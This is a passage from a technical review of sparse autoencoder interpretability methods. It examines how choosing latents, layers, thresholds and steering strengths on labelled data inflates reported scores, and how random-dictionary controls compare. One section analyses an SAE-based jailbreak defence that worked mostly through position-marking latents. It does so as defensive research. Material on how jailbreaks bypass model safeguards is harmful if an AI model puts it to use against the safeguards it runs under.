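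In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the reused questions than on held-out questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Testing on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh data correct the chosen candidate's score but do not improve the choice. With 16 questions, the winning instructions kept between 1% and 51% of their measured lead over the other candidates.

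### An audit with real labels

In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) measured the effect of selecting on the test data in a medical dataset with far more candidate measurements than people. The dataset has blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without it, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity for each person. They ranked the measurements by how strongly they differed between the two groups, kept the top 50, and trained a regularised logistic regression on them. They scored the model with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the people into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been tested.

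When they ranked the measurements on all 59 people before dividing them, the AUROC was 0.998. When they repeated the ranking inside each training set, without the test group's labels, it was 0.711. The people, folds and model were the same both times, so the difference of 0.287 comes entirely from letting the ranking use the test labels. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is wide, from 0.096 to 0.477, because there were so few people. A random forest, a different kind of classifier, fell from 0.963 to 0.747.

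The noise calculation makes the 0.998 less surprising. With groups of 40 and 19, the best of 22,277 measurements unrelated to the disease would reach an AUROC of about 0.8 on its own, and the regression could combine fifty such measurements.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis also ranked the measurements by variance, which uses no labels. The AUROC was 0.502 when they ranked on everyone and 0.518 when they ranked inside the training sets, and they conclude that unsupervised filtering causes no inflation. This must be true of inflation from label leakage, since a ranking that uses no labels cannot leak them, but their experiment is a weak test of it. The regression they inspected, fitted to 1,000 measurements chosen by variance, had shrunk every coefficient to zero, and a model that ignores its inputs scores at chance with or without leakage.

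The same comparison shows that labels helped even without leakage. Within the training sets, ranking by label instead of by variance raised the regression's AUROC from 0.518 to 0.711. That increase is two fifths of the total apparent gain from labels, which was about 0.48. The rest disappeared when the ranking could not use the test labels.

Held-out examples can also be closely related to the examples on the other side of the split. In a second dataset, Datta and Miranda Soberanis analysed 195 voice recordings from 32 people. The AUROC was 0.892 when recordings of the same person could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.693 when they kept each person's recordings together. Texts from one website, or written by one language model from one template, could inflate a latent's score in the same way if they fall on both sides.

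### What labels can find among random directions

Even with fresh test data, a high score may be weak evidence about the dictionary's training. In a simplified model, activations have 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, and vary equally in every direction. The activations for cooking texts are shifted from those for other texts by ten standard deviations in one direction. A probe could separate the two groups almost perfectly.

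A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the shift, so it is useless for detecting cooking. But the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. Along that direction the groups are 0.9 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.74 on fresh texts, however many are collected. Finding it requires labels but no training. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the figure for a real concept could be higher or lower.

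Korznikov and colleagues tested how close such a pool can come to the usual SAE scores. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text, and compared them with three controls trained on the same data. In the frozen-decoder control, the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns as usual. The soft-frozen control lets the decoder directions move, but after every step it pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has dropped below 0.8. In the frozen-encoder control, the directions that determine when a latent is active stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

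They then measured the accuracy of single-latent probing, with each latent selected by difference in means, on tasks such as identifying a text's language or an author's profession. Guessing scores 0.50. With an L0 of 160, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the frozen-decoder control 0.69, averaged over three seeds. With an L0 of 225, both scored 0.70. Scores on other standard measures were similarly close, such as 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the latents.

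They attribute these numbers to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents, they write, some will "inevitably correlate with concept clusters by chance". The benchmark measures accuracy on test examples, so luck on the selection examples cannot explain the numbers. "Chance" must therefore mean where the random directions happened to point, as in the simplified model.

### How random were the controls?

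Each of the three controls fixes some weights and trains the rest, so none is a fully random dictionary. For probing, this matters most in the frozen-decoder control, which produced the 0.69. A probe uses only the encoder's output, and this control still trains the encoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) showed that probing doesn't depend on the decoder by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. Probing accuracy with the five best latents fell only from 0.858 to 0.857.

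The frozen encoder is therefore the better control for probing. At layer 12 it scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. It kept 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment at a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, with two types of SAE, and in those runs the share ranged from 61% to 80%. So when labels are used to choose the latent, random directions with learned thresholds provide roughly two thirds of a single trained latent's advantage over guessing, and training the encoder provides the rest.

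It is less certain that scale is the reason. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the activation's 2,304 raw coordinates scored 0.65 at the same layer, and a frozen encoder with 32 times as many candidates did no better. This doesn't rule scale out, because the two results come from different studies and a trained model's coordinates are not random directions. Varying only the width of a frozen-encoder dictionary would be a more direct test.

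The soft-frozen control has a different weakness, which is that a cosine of 0.8 leaves a great deal of freedom in 2,304 dimensions. Let $u$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ some feature of the model at right angles to it. The direction

$$v = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, about thirty times what a random direction would typically have. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has essentially no chance of lying within the permitted distance of a given feature, and infer that the control cannot learn meaningful directions. But this only shows that a latent cannot match a feature with a cosine near 1. It can still learn to point substantially towards one.

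Their results with tighter constraints fit this reading. The table also includes results for their fully frozen decoder and frozen encoder, with all starting directions drawn uniformly at random.

| What training could change | Variance explained | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.80 of its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
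| Decoder within cosine 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Encoder only | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Decoder and thresholds only | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city belongs to, without altering other facts. The score stays close to the trained level when the decoder can move a fair distance, but falls to 0.562 when the decoder cannot move at all. Probing scores don't show this trend, which is expected if the decoder doesn't affect them directly.

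The table also shows that no single control matched the trained SAE on everything. The abstract's probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing. The abstract's editing figure, 0.73 against 0.72, comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing. For each control, the main results also use whichever way of drawing the random directions performed better. Taking the best of several controls is a sensible way to set a high bar for SAEs, but it is itself a selection on scores, and it makes "match" sound stronger than the individual comparisons do.

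In 21 of 30 probing comparisons, the trained SAE scored significantly higher than the control. The gap was widest at layer 19 of Gemma, where one type of SAE scored 0.813 and its best control scored 0.736. Korznikov and colleagues report this as a 9.5% difference, but they calculate it from the full score, which includes the 0.50 expected from guessing. The control's margin over guessing was about a quarter smaller than the trained SAE's. At layer 12, the scores of 0.69 and 0.72 did not differ significantly, but three seeds are too few to establish that they are equal. Chanin found that the single-latent scores of two SAEs must differ by about 0.035 for one run of each to separate them reliably.

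Korznikov and colleagues found in a separate experiment that SAEs can score well and still learn poorly. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, made some features much rarer than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. They criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs but do not conclude that SAEs fail in general. The evidence supports that narrower claim well, since even the frozen encoder does much better at probing than most readers would expect of random directions.

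### Tests with other random and untrained dictionaries

Chanin came closer to a fully random dictionary by randomising all the weights of an SAE with about 16,000 latents, also for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He set one common threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the original. With the five best latents, the random SAE scored 0.744 and the trained one 0.858, so the random SAE had 68% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Chanin warns that a casual user might mistake such a dictionary for "a weak but meaningful SAE". On causal editing, the trained SAE scored 0.697 and the random one 0.291, the same level as the SAE with shuffled decoder directions.

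This agrees well with the frozen-encoder results, even though Chanin used a smaller dictionary, five latents instead of one, and no training. Using labels to select among random directions can give fairly good results, but training adds a further improvement that also appears on fresh data.

An untrained dictionary can do better if its directions come from the model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds 16,000 concepts from the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn a language model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. Under the same probing protocol on Gemma 3, this dictionary achieved 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. The language model had already learned useful directions and the labels were used to select among them, so training an SAE added little, at least on this test.

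Results from outside language are similarly mixed. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) examines a model of health records and finds that random directions beat the SAE on some measures of how selectively features respond. Another simple alternative, thresholded coordinates of the activation, matched simple rules about patients better than the SAE did, even though it left 81% of the variance in the activations unexplained and the SAE left only 0.2%.

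Random dictionaries do worse when the task uses all the latents rather than the one that labels pick out as best. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matches corresponding entries in different collections, such as biomedical vocabularies, by comparing their latent values and giving rare latents more weight. As a control, it replaces the trained encoder with a random one that has the same number of latents (131,072) and the same sparsity. On the biomedical tasks, the trained SAE beat the random one by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The random dictionary also did worse than the original activations. These results are consistent with random dictionaries looking good on probing because of label-based selection, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to prove it.

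Comparisons with random dictionaries also depend on how researchers match them. The random-decoder SAEs in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), trained on a vision model, had about twice as many active latents as the ordinary SAEs in one setting and four times as many in another, but reconstructed the activations less well. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, switched off rarely active latents in a trained dictionary and in a random one, and measured how much the language model's predictions changed. The trained latents had about 0.7 times the effect of the random ones, but 1.7 times the effect after each was divided by the size of the change made to the activation.

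*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. It finds that SAEs trained on models with random weights often get interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. Latents may therefore be easy to describe partly because of regularities in the text, which even a random network preserves.

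Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Single-latent probing accuracy barely changed with the amount of data, but the learned latents changed a great deal. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched latents in the full-data dictionary, compared with 29% at 50 million. If two dictionaries contain mostly different latents and researchers can use labels to pick an equally good one from each, the probing score is weak evidence of which latents training produced.

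Probing scores still depend partly on the quality of the dictionary. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and compared each SAE's probing score with how well its directions matched those features. For single latents, the rank correlation was 0.70. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified the features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs. When labels are used to choose several latents from a reasonably good dictionary, improving the dictionary further hardly affects the score.

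## What do latents chosen by activation difference respond to?

A latent may not detect the concept the researcher had in mind, even if it comes from a well-trained dictionary and scores highly on new texts. A contrast set defines a concept only as whatever differs between its two groups of texts. If the groups also differ in topic, length or vocabulary, the selected latent may respond to one of those differences instead.

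Suppose a researcher collects 100 texts in which someone reasons through a problem and 100 in which nobody does. The word "therefore" appears in 90 of the reasoning texts and 10 of the others, and one latent is active exactly when it appears. Another latent responds to reasoning however it is worded, but makes mistakes. It is active on 80 of the reasoning texts and 5 of the others. For a latent that is simply on or off,

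$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share active in one group} - \text{share active in the other}).$$

The word latent scores 0.90 and the reasoning latent 0.875, so she selects the word latent. Testing on more texts from the same sources would confirm her choice, because "therefore" would be just as common in them. She could expose the mistake with a test set in which half the texts in each group contain "therefore". The word latent would then score 0.5, while the reasoning latent would stay at 0.875 if its activity doesn't depend on the word.

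### Inserting a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether this happens with real latents. They compared reasoning text from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, with the Pile, a large collection of general text. They cut the texts to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest value in each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference in group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and took the top 100 as candidates. They ran 22 configurations, covering six models, several layers, both datasets and, in two runs, other ranking rules.

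The latents selected depended strongly on the dataset. At the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, the two datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 candidates. A latent that tracked reasoning in general should be a candidate in both.

For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these tokens into passages from the Pile, for example three at the start, and measured how much the latent's activity rose. They tried eight insertion methods and classified each latent by the method with the largest effect. A rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations counted as large and one of at least 0.2 as small.

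| Model | Candidates with a large rise | Candidates with at least a small rise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The ranges cover the layers and datasets tested with Cohen's $d$. In their summary, Ma and colleagues say that 45% to 90% of candidates were activated, which is the range for their 14 main configurations. The range across all 22 configurations is 43% to 96%.

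Taking the best of eight insertions favours a positive result, but chance cannot explain these results, because with 500 passages in each condition, a latent that did not respond to the inserted words would show even a small rise less than 1% of the time. The size of the effect is less clear. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, insertion closed 94% of the gap in mean activity between ordinary and reasoning text, but only 36% of the gap in median activity. Most effects in the Gemma 2 models were small.

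### Counterexamples written by a language model

For each configuration, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, up to 20 of the candidates that did not respond to inserted words. Gemini proposed what each latent detected, then searched for counterexamples to the claim that it detected reasoning. It wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the latent, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that the latent would no longer activate. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning data, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds.

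None of the 248 latents in the main configurations or the 126 tested in the supplementary runs met the criteria for a reasoning latent. One latent, for instance, was active on reasoning that handled parts of a problem "separately" or "individually", but also on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately".

This part of the evidence is weaker than the insertion test. Planning how to pack china is arguably reasoning, and some paraphrases changed more than the wording. In one, a first-person account of working out a subtraction became a statement of the steps and their results. A persistent search might also find counterexamples for latents whose meaning nobody disputes. Running the same procedure on a latent for cooking or French would show how informative a result of zero is.

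The contrast set was also crude. Mathematical reasoning differs from general web text in topic and style as well as in reasoning, so many candidate latents unsurprisingly responded to style. Comparing reasoned and direct answers to the same questions would remove some of these differences. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents selected by activation, and acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread across many latents.

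### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why an SAE might favour words over reasoning. They model the activation for a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The random part represents the many ways to word and arrange the same reasoning. They assume an ideal dictionary with one latent for each direction, and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' absolute values. The best code then moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and coordinates smaller than that disappear.

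Take $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue has all its strength in one coordinate and keeps 0.8 of it. If the reasoning part is spread over four directions, a typical coordinate is 0.5, and about half of the squared length survives. If it is spread over 100 directions, a typical coordinate is 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, and only about 1% survives. In general, the expected squared length that survives is at most

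$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents. Both results assume that reasoning has no stable direction. If it had one, the sparse code would keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. The theory therefore shows how an SAE could lose reasoning that is spread out, but not whether reasoning is spread out in real models. They describe the theory's value as motivational.

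Training SAEs on longer stretches of text may reduce the problem. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation of passages of 32 to 512 tokens. After they removed cue words from the test texts, one of these SAEs still detected 66% of the cases where the text abandoned one plan for another, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%.

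### The case for reasoning latents

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained the SAE that Ma and colleagues used for the DeepSeek model. The paper predates Ma and colleagues' tests and does not address them. Ma and colleagues chose their own candidate latents from the SAE rather than setting out to test the ones in the earlier paper.

Galichin and colleagues picked ten words that were much more common in the model's reasoning than in formal solutions, and scored latents by how concentrated their activity was around those words. They read examples for the top 200 latents and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Amplifying one of these raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 16 to 20 of the 30 problems (53.3% to 66.7%).

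Gains like this are weak evidence about what a latent represents. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) steered the same model on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points when they steered with a latent chosen by Galichin and colleagues' score, and by 3.6 points when they amplified a random fifth of the dictionary's latents.

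Galichin and colleagues have better evidence from the model's training history. None of the 46 latents had a close match in an SAE trained on the base model, which had not yet had reasoning training. When they trained that SAE further on reasoning text processed by the base model, 4% of the latents appeared. When they switched to the reasoning model, 60% did. The words alone can't easily explain the increase, because the base model had processed the same kind of text. But the increase shows only that reasoning training changed these directions, which could also happen if the model learned a new use for "wait".

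### A defence that worked for another reason

Lin and colleagues found a clearer confound in a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. Assogba and colleagues had compared plain harmful requests with the same requests embedded in jailbreak prompts, and selected the latents whose activity on the request differed most. The request was worded identically in both, but it came at the start of the prompt only in the plain version.

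When Lin and colleagues reproduced the selection, they got 25 latents, 21 of which marked position rather than harm, as they were active almost exclusively on the first token of the plain prompt. The defence worked mostly through these 21. Steering with them raised the rate of safe responses to a new kind of disguise from 51% to 91%. Steering with the other four, which responded to content, gave 50%, and a random direction of the same size as the 21 gave 63%.

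Lin and colleagues detected this with a measure of how much context a latent uses. For a latent with value $z$ at the last of $T$ tokens, they compute how sensitive $z$ is to each token's input vector $x_t$, convert the sensitivities into shares, and take the entropy:

$$p_t = \frac{\lVert \partial z/\partial x_t \rVert^2}{\sum_{s}\lVert \partial z/\partial x_s \rVert^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

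A latent that depends on one token scores zero, and one that depends equally on 32 tokens scores 5 bits. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for the name "Robert" scored near the bottom of the scale, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0. Lin and colleagues also repeated Ma and colleagues' insertion test. In 73% to 84% of pairs, the latent that didn't respond to inserted words scored higher than the one that responded strongly. The score is therefore useful for screening, but dependence on many tokens doesn't prove that a latent represents reasoning.

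### Detecting a concept and producing it

As in AxBench, a latent that detects a concept may still fail to produce it. When Ma and colleagues amplified their three highest-ranked candidate reasoning latents, none improved accuracy on either of two benchmarks. Two reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 38% to 14% and 20%, although weaker amplification might have reduced it less.

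The input score of Arad and colleagues measures how far a latent's most activating tokens match the 20 that its decoder direction promotes most. The output score measures how strongly amplifying the latent promotes those 20 tokens. If the highest-ranked of them has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens after amplification, then

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \;-\; \text{the same quantity without amplification}.$$

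Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is almost 1 for any likely token. The output score is therefore close to the token's probability after steering. One latent for "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues then steered with many latents and counted how often the 20 tokens appeared in each generated text. The average count was about 0.5 to 0.6 without a filter, and 1.1 to 1.4 for latents with output scores above 0.9. Discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because the filter and the count use the same 20 tokens.

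The filter's gains on AxBench are more independent evidence, because a language model grades the text there. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the steering score rose steadily as the filter became stricter. At layer 20, the three weaker thresholds raised the score only from 0.293 to between 0.325 and 0.373, but the strictest raised it to 0.546.

### Steering with the top-ranked latents

Many steering methods combine a hundred or more latents, so they depend on the whole ranking, not just the top latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) tests four ways of ranking latents from labelled contrasts: by difference in average activity, by difference in how often they are active, by both together, and by mutual information. The tasks are steering sentiment, reducing toxic language, and choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge.

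Success rose at first as more latents were added, then levelled off or fell. In another experiment, the researchers kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from roughly the next hundred, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. This shows that better sets exist, but the best of 32 draws will often look good by luck. In a later comparison, replacing part of the set with random latents lowered success on average, so the ranking is informative.

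The proposed method keeps some highly ranked latents and fills the remaining places with latents whose decoder directions are similar to theirs. SAEs often split one concept among several latents, and some of the useful ones may rank low. On two models, the method improved results for all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking rule. The gains were mostly small, averaging 1.4 percentage points and ranging from 0.02 to 4.5.

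The labelled ranking also limits what the method can find. For toxic language, the five latents with the largest average differences included ones described as vulgar expressions and anger, but also one described as medical test results. Its neighbours included a latent for punctuation.

### Which filters need labels?

Some filters avoid contrast sets but still use human judgements about the concept. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), for example, keeps only the latents that make chosen keywords more likely, which eliminates over 99% of the dictionary. It then ranks the remaining latents by how well they control the model's reasoning strategy.

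| Filter or test | Labels it uses |
|---|---|
| Activation difference | the group of each text |
| Activity around reasoning words | a hand-picked word list, then a person's reading of examples |
| Effect on keywords, then measured control | a keyword list and judgements of the steered text |
| Similar neighbours | none to find the neighbours, but the starting ranking needs the group of each text |
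| Inserted words | which texts contain reasoning |
| Written counterexamples | a language model's judgements |
| Entropy of context use | none |
| Input score | none |
| Output score | none |

The three measures that use no labels also don't indicate which concept the researcher wants. A high output score shows that amplifying a latent will make the model produce certain words, but to find the latent that makes the model write about cooking, the researcher still has to search the remaining latents with labelled texts or read their descriptions.

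## How do choices of layer, sparsity, strength and threshold use labels?

Before the cooking researcher can rank latents, she has to choose a layer, a dictionary and a way of turning token values into one number per text. Afterwards she needs a cut-off or a steering strength. She can make each of these choices by trying several options and keeping the one that scores best on labelled texts.

| Setting | Typical options | Labelled score that usually decides it |
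|---|---|---|
| Layer | any layer of the model | probing accuracy or AUROC |
| Dictionary width | 16,000 to a million latents | probing accuracy or AUROC, averaged over tasks |
| L0 | 50 to several hundred | probing accuracy or AUROC, averaged over tasks |
| Number of latents kept ($k$) | 1 to 128 | probing accuracy or AUROC |
| Token pooling | last, average or highest value | detection AUROC |
| Score normalisation | none, or rescaling to a fixed range | F1 or accuracy at a fixed cut-off |
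| Decision threshold | any value | F1 or accuracy |
| Steering strength | 6 to 14 values | a language-model judge's grades |

Even a seemingly minor choice, such as how to combine a text's token values into one score, can use labels. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues used the highest token value in each text when they used labels to select latents, but the average when they computed the final detection scores. Either is reasonable, but a researcher who tries both and reports the higher AUROC has used labels to choose between them.

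They also rescaled each method's scores so that the lowest-scoring text in the evaluation set got 0 and the highest-scoring got 1. This uses the test texts but not their labels, and it can't change the AUROC. It can change F1 at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, because one text with a very high score may push all the others below 0.5. If the researcher then switches to another normalisation because F1 improves, she has used the labels to choose it.

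To compute their F1 scores, Wu and colleagues used the threshold that maximised F1, and they do not mention choosing it on separate texts. On a balanced test set, even a useless detector can get an F1 of 0.67 with a tuned threshold, because the threshold can be set so that every text is flagged.

### How the options multiply

Suppose the researcher tries four layers, three widths, five sparsities and five values of $k$. She has

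$$4 \times 3 \times 5 \times 5 = 300$$

candidates, and each one involves its own search through thousands of latents. Adding three kinds of pooling would make 900. Identifying one candidate out of 300 takes only about 8 bits, but the search leaves plenty of room for luck. If all 300 were truly 85% accurate and she compared them on 200 validation texts, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The best of 300 independent candidates would then measure about 92%. Real candidates share a model and a set of texts, so they offer fewer independent tries. If they behaved like 20 independent candidates, the best would still measure about 90%.

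She could also tune one setting at a time, holding the others fixed. That takes at most 17 comparisons, so a good result is less likely to be due to luck, but she may miss the best combination.

### A probing study with 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues designed a comparison with this problem in mind, to test whether SAEs would help someone who needs a good probe from any source. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences or spam, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B.

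Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the $k$ latents whose mean activation differed most between classes on the training examples. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the original activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each method, validation data were used to choose among ten hyperparameter values.

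They call their main test the "quiver of arrows", with each probing method as an arrow. On each dataset, the method with the highest validation AUROC is chosen, and only its test AUROC counts. If $B$ is the set of baselines, $S$ the set of SAE probes, and $m(\cdot)$ the method chosen from a set, the gain from having SAEs is

$$\text{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{m(B \cup S)} - \text{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{m(B)}.$$

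This rule prevents the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test AUROC, which could have put SAEs ahead by luck alone.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 training examples | quiver | chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight loss on average |
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | quiver | no average gain |
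| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positives, from 5% to 95% | quiver | no average gain |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped labels, from 0 to 50% | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no average gain |
| Covariate shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

The last four rows cover the difficult regimes where Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help. For label noise and covariate shift, they stopped using the quiver, which picks a probe by its validation score, because the validation data in those regimes differ from the test data and validation scores are therefore a poor guide to test performance. In a smaller replication on Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again failed to improve on the baselines.

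The quiver also works less well when data are very scarce. With a handful of examples, most methods have a perfect validation AUROC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. At the smallest sizes, the test therefore mostly compares SAE probes directly with baselines, and validation scores have little effect on which method is selected.

Pooling strongly affected how often SAE probes beat the baselines. In the main experiments, which used only the last token, they did so on 2.2% of datasets. When the team took each latent's highest value over all tokens, the share rose to 19.6%. The team then gave the baselines a comparable advantage by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both methods. The share fell to 8.7%. The team describes a random sample of 60 datasets for this experiment,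 but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46, so these differences may rest on very few tasks. Even so, the 19.6% figure overstates the benefit of SAEs, because part of the gain came from giving their probes more tokens than the baselines had.

### Which way could its own tuning have biased the result?

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. This could bias the comparison against SAEs. A baseline uses the whole activation and can combine many weak cues, but a probe on 16 latents needs a layer where a few latents match the concept well. That layer may differ by task.

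A reader raised this point under *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team's blog post about the study, and suggested adding each method to the quiver at several layers. The reply was that this would probably not make a big difference, but that the fixed layer "favours probes somewhat over SAEs". AxBench provides a little evidence that layer 20 was not a bad layer for SAEs, since latents chosen with labels did better there than at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the only other layer tested.

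The choice of dictionaries could have biased the result the other way, in favor of SAEs. Before the main experiments, the team trained probes on every available SAE at layer 20, for a range of $k$, and compared their average test AUROC across all the datasets. Width made little difference, but a higher L0 and a larger $k$ helped, so the team kept the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths and used $k = 16$ and $k = 128$. The same test examples were also used for the reported scores, so any luck in the selection would have raised the SAE results. The team acknowledges this as "a slight leakage of test data".

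Averaging over datasets keeps the effect of that luck small. Suppose 100 configurations are equally good and chance shifts each one's AUROC by about 0.02 on a single dataset. Picking the best configuration separately for each dataset would overestimate its AUROC by about 0.05. Choosing one configuration for all 113 datasets lets chance errors largely cancel. If the datasets were independent, the error in the average would be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{113} \approx 10.6$, and the overestimate would be about 0.005. The true reduction is smaller because many datasets share a source (six, for example, are about people's occupations). The team also followed broad trends instead of picking a single winner, which further reduces the effect of luck.

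Averaging across tasks doesn't remove the bias from the choice of layer, because that bias is systematic. If layer 20 suits baselines better than SAEs on most tasks, the average will favor baselines too.

The study is therefore strong evidence that SAE probes add little at layer 20, since they didn't help even with a slight advantage from the test data. It is weaker evidence about SAEs whose layer has been tuned for each task. The quiver may also have put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, because adding more probes makes it easier to pick one that looks good only on validation data. But SAE probes also did worse on average when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline.

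AxBench has a similar small leak that favours its trained methods, because Wu and colleagues tuned those methods on ten concepts that overlap with the 500 they report. Even if tuning had raised the AUROC of all ten by 0.05, the average over the 500 would have risen by only 0.001.

### Steering strength chosen by a judge

The best steering strength differs from concept to concept. In AxBench, stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction. It also made the concept more prominent, although in earlier layers this effect reversed at high strengths. Wu and colleagues therefore chose a strength for each concept and method, using five instructions to choose it and five others to compute the reported score. They tried 14 strengths, each a fixed multiple of the concept's highest recorded activation.

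For each concept, the selection half alone requires 70 answers, each graded three times by the language-model judge, for a total of 210 grades. These grades are labels, so steering relied on labels even with the latent that AxBench identifies by its description. A researcher who picked a single strength for all concepts in advance should expect a lower score than the published one. The comparison between steering methods is still fair in this respect, because AxBench tuned all their strengths in the same way. Prompting scored highest, although it had no strength to tune.

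The reporting half matters a great deal with so few instructions. Suppose a latent steers equally well at all 14 strengths, and each answer scores 1 with probability one sixth and 0 otherwise, so the true average is 0.17. If the answers are independent, the strength that scores best on the selection half will average about 0.48 there, nearly three times the true average, but 0.17 on the reporting half.

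Choosing the strength on one half of the instructions and testing it on the other prevents test leakage, but the choice still depends on labels. The split also doesn't correct for the judge's biases. If the judge gives high grades to answers that merely repeat the concept's name, a strength that produces such answers will be chosen on the first half and score well on the second.

### Choosing settings without labels

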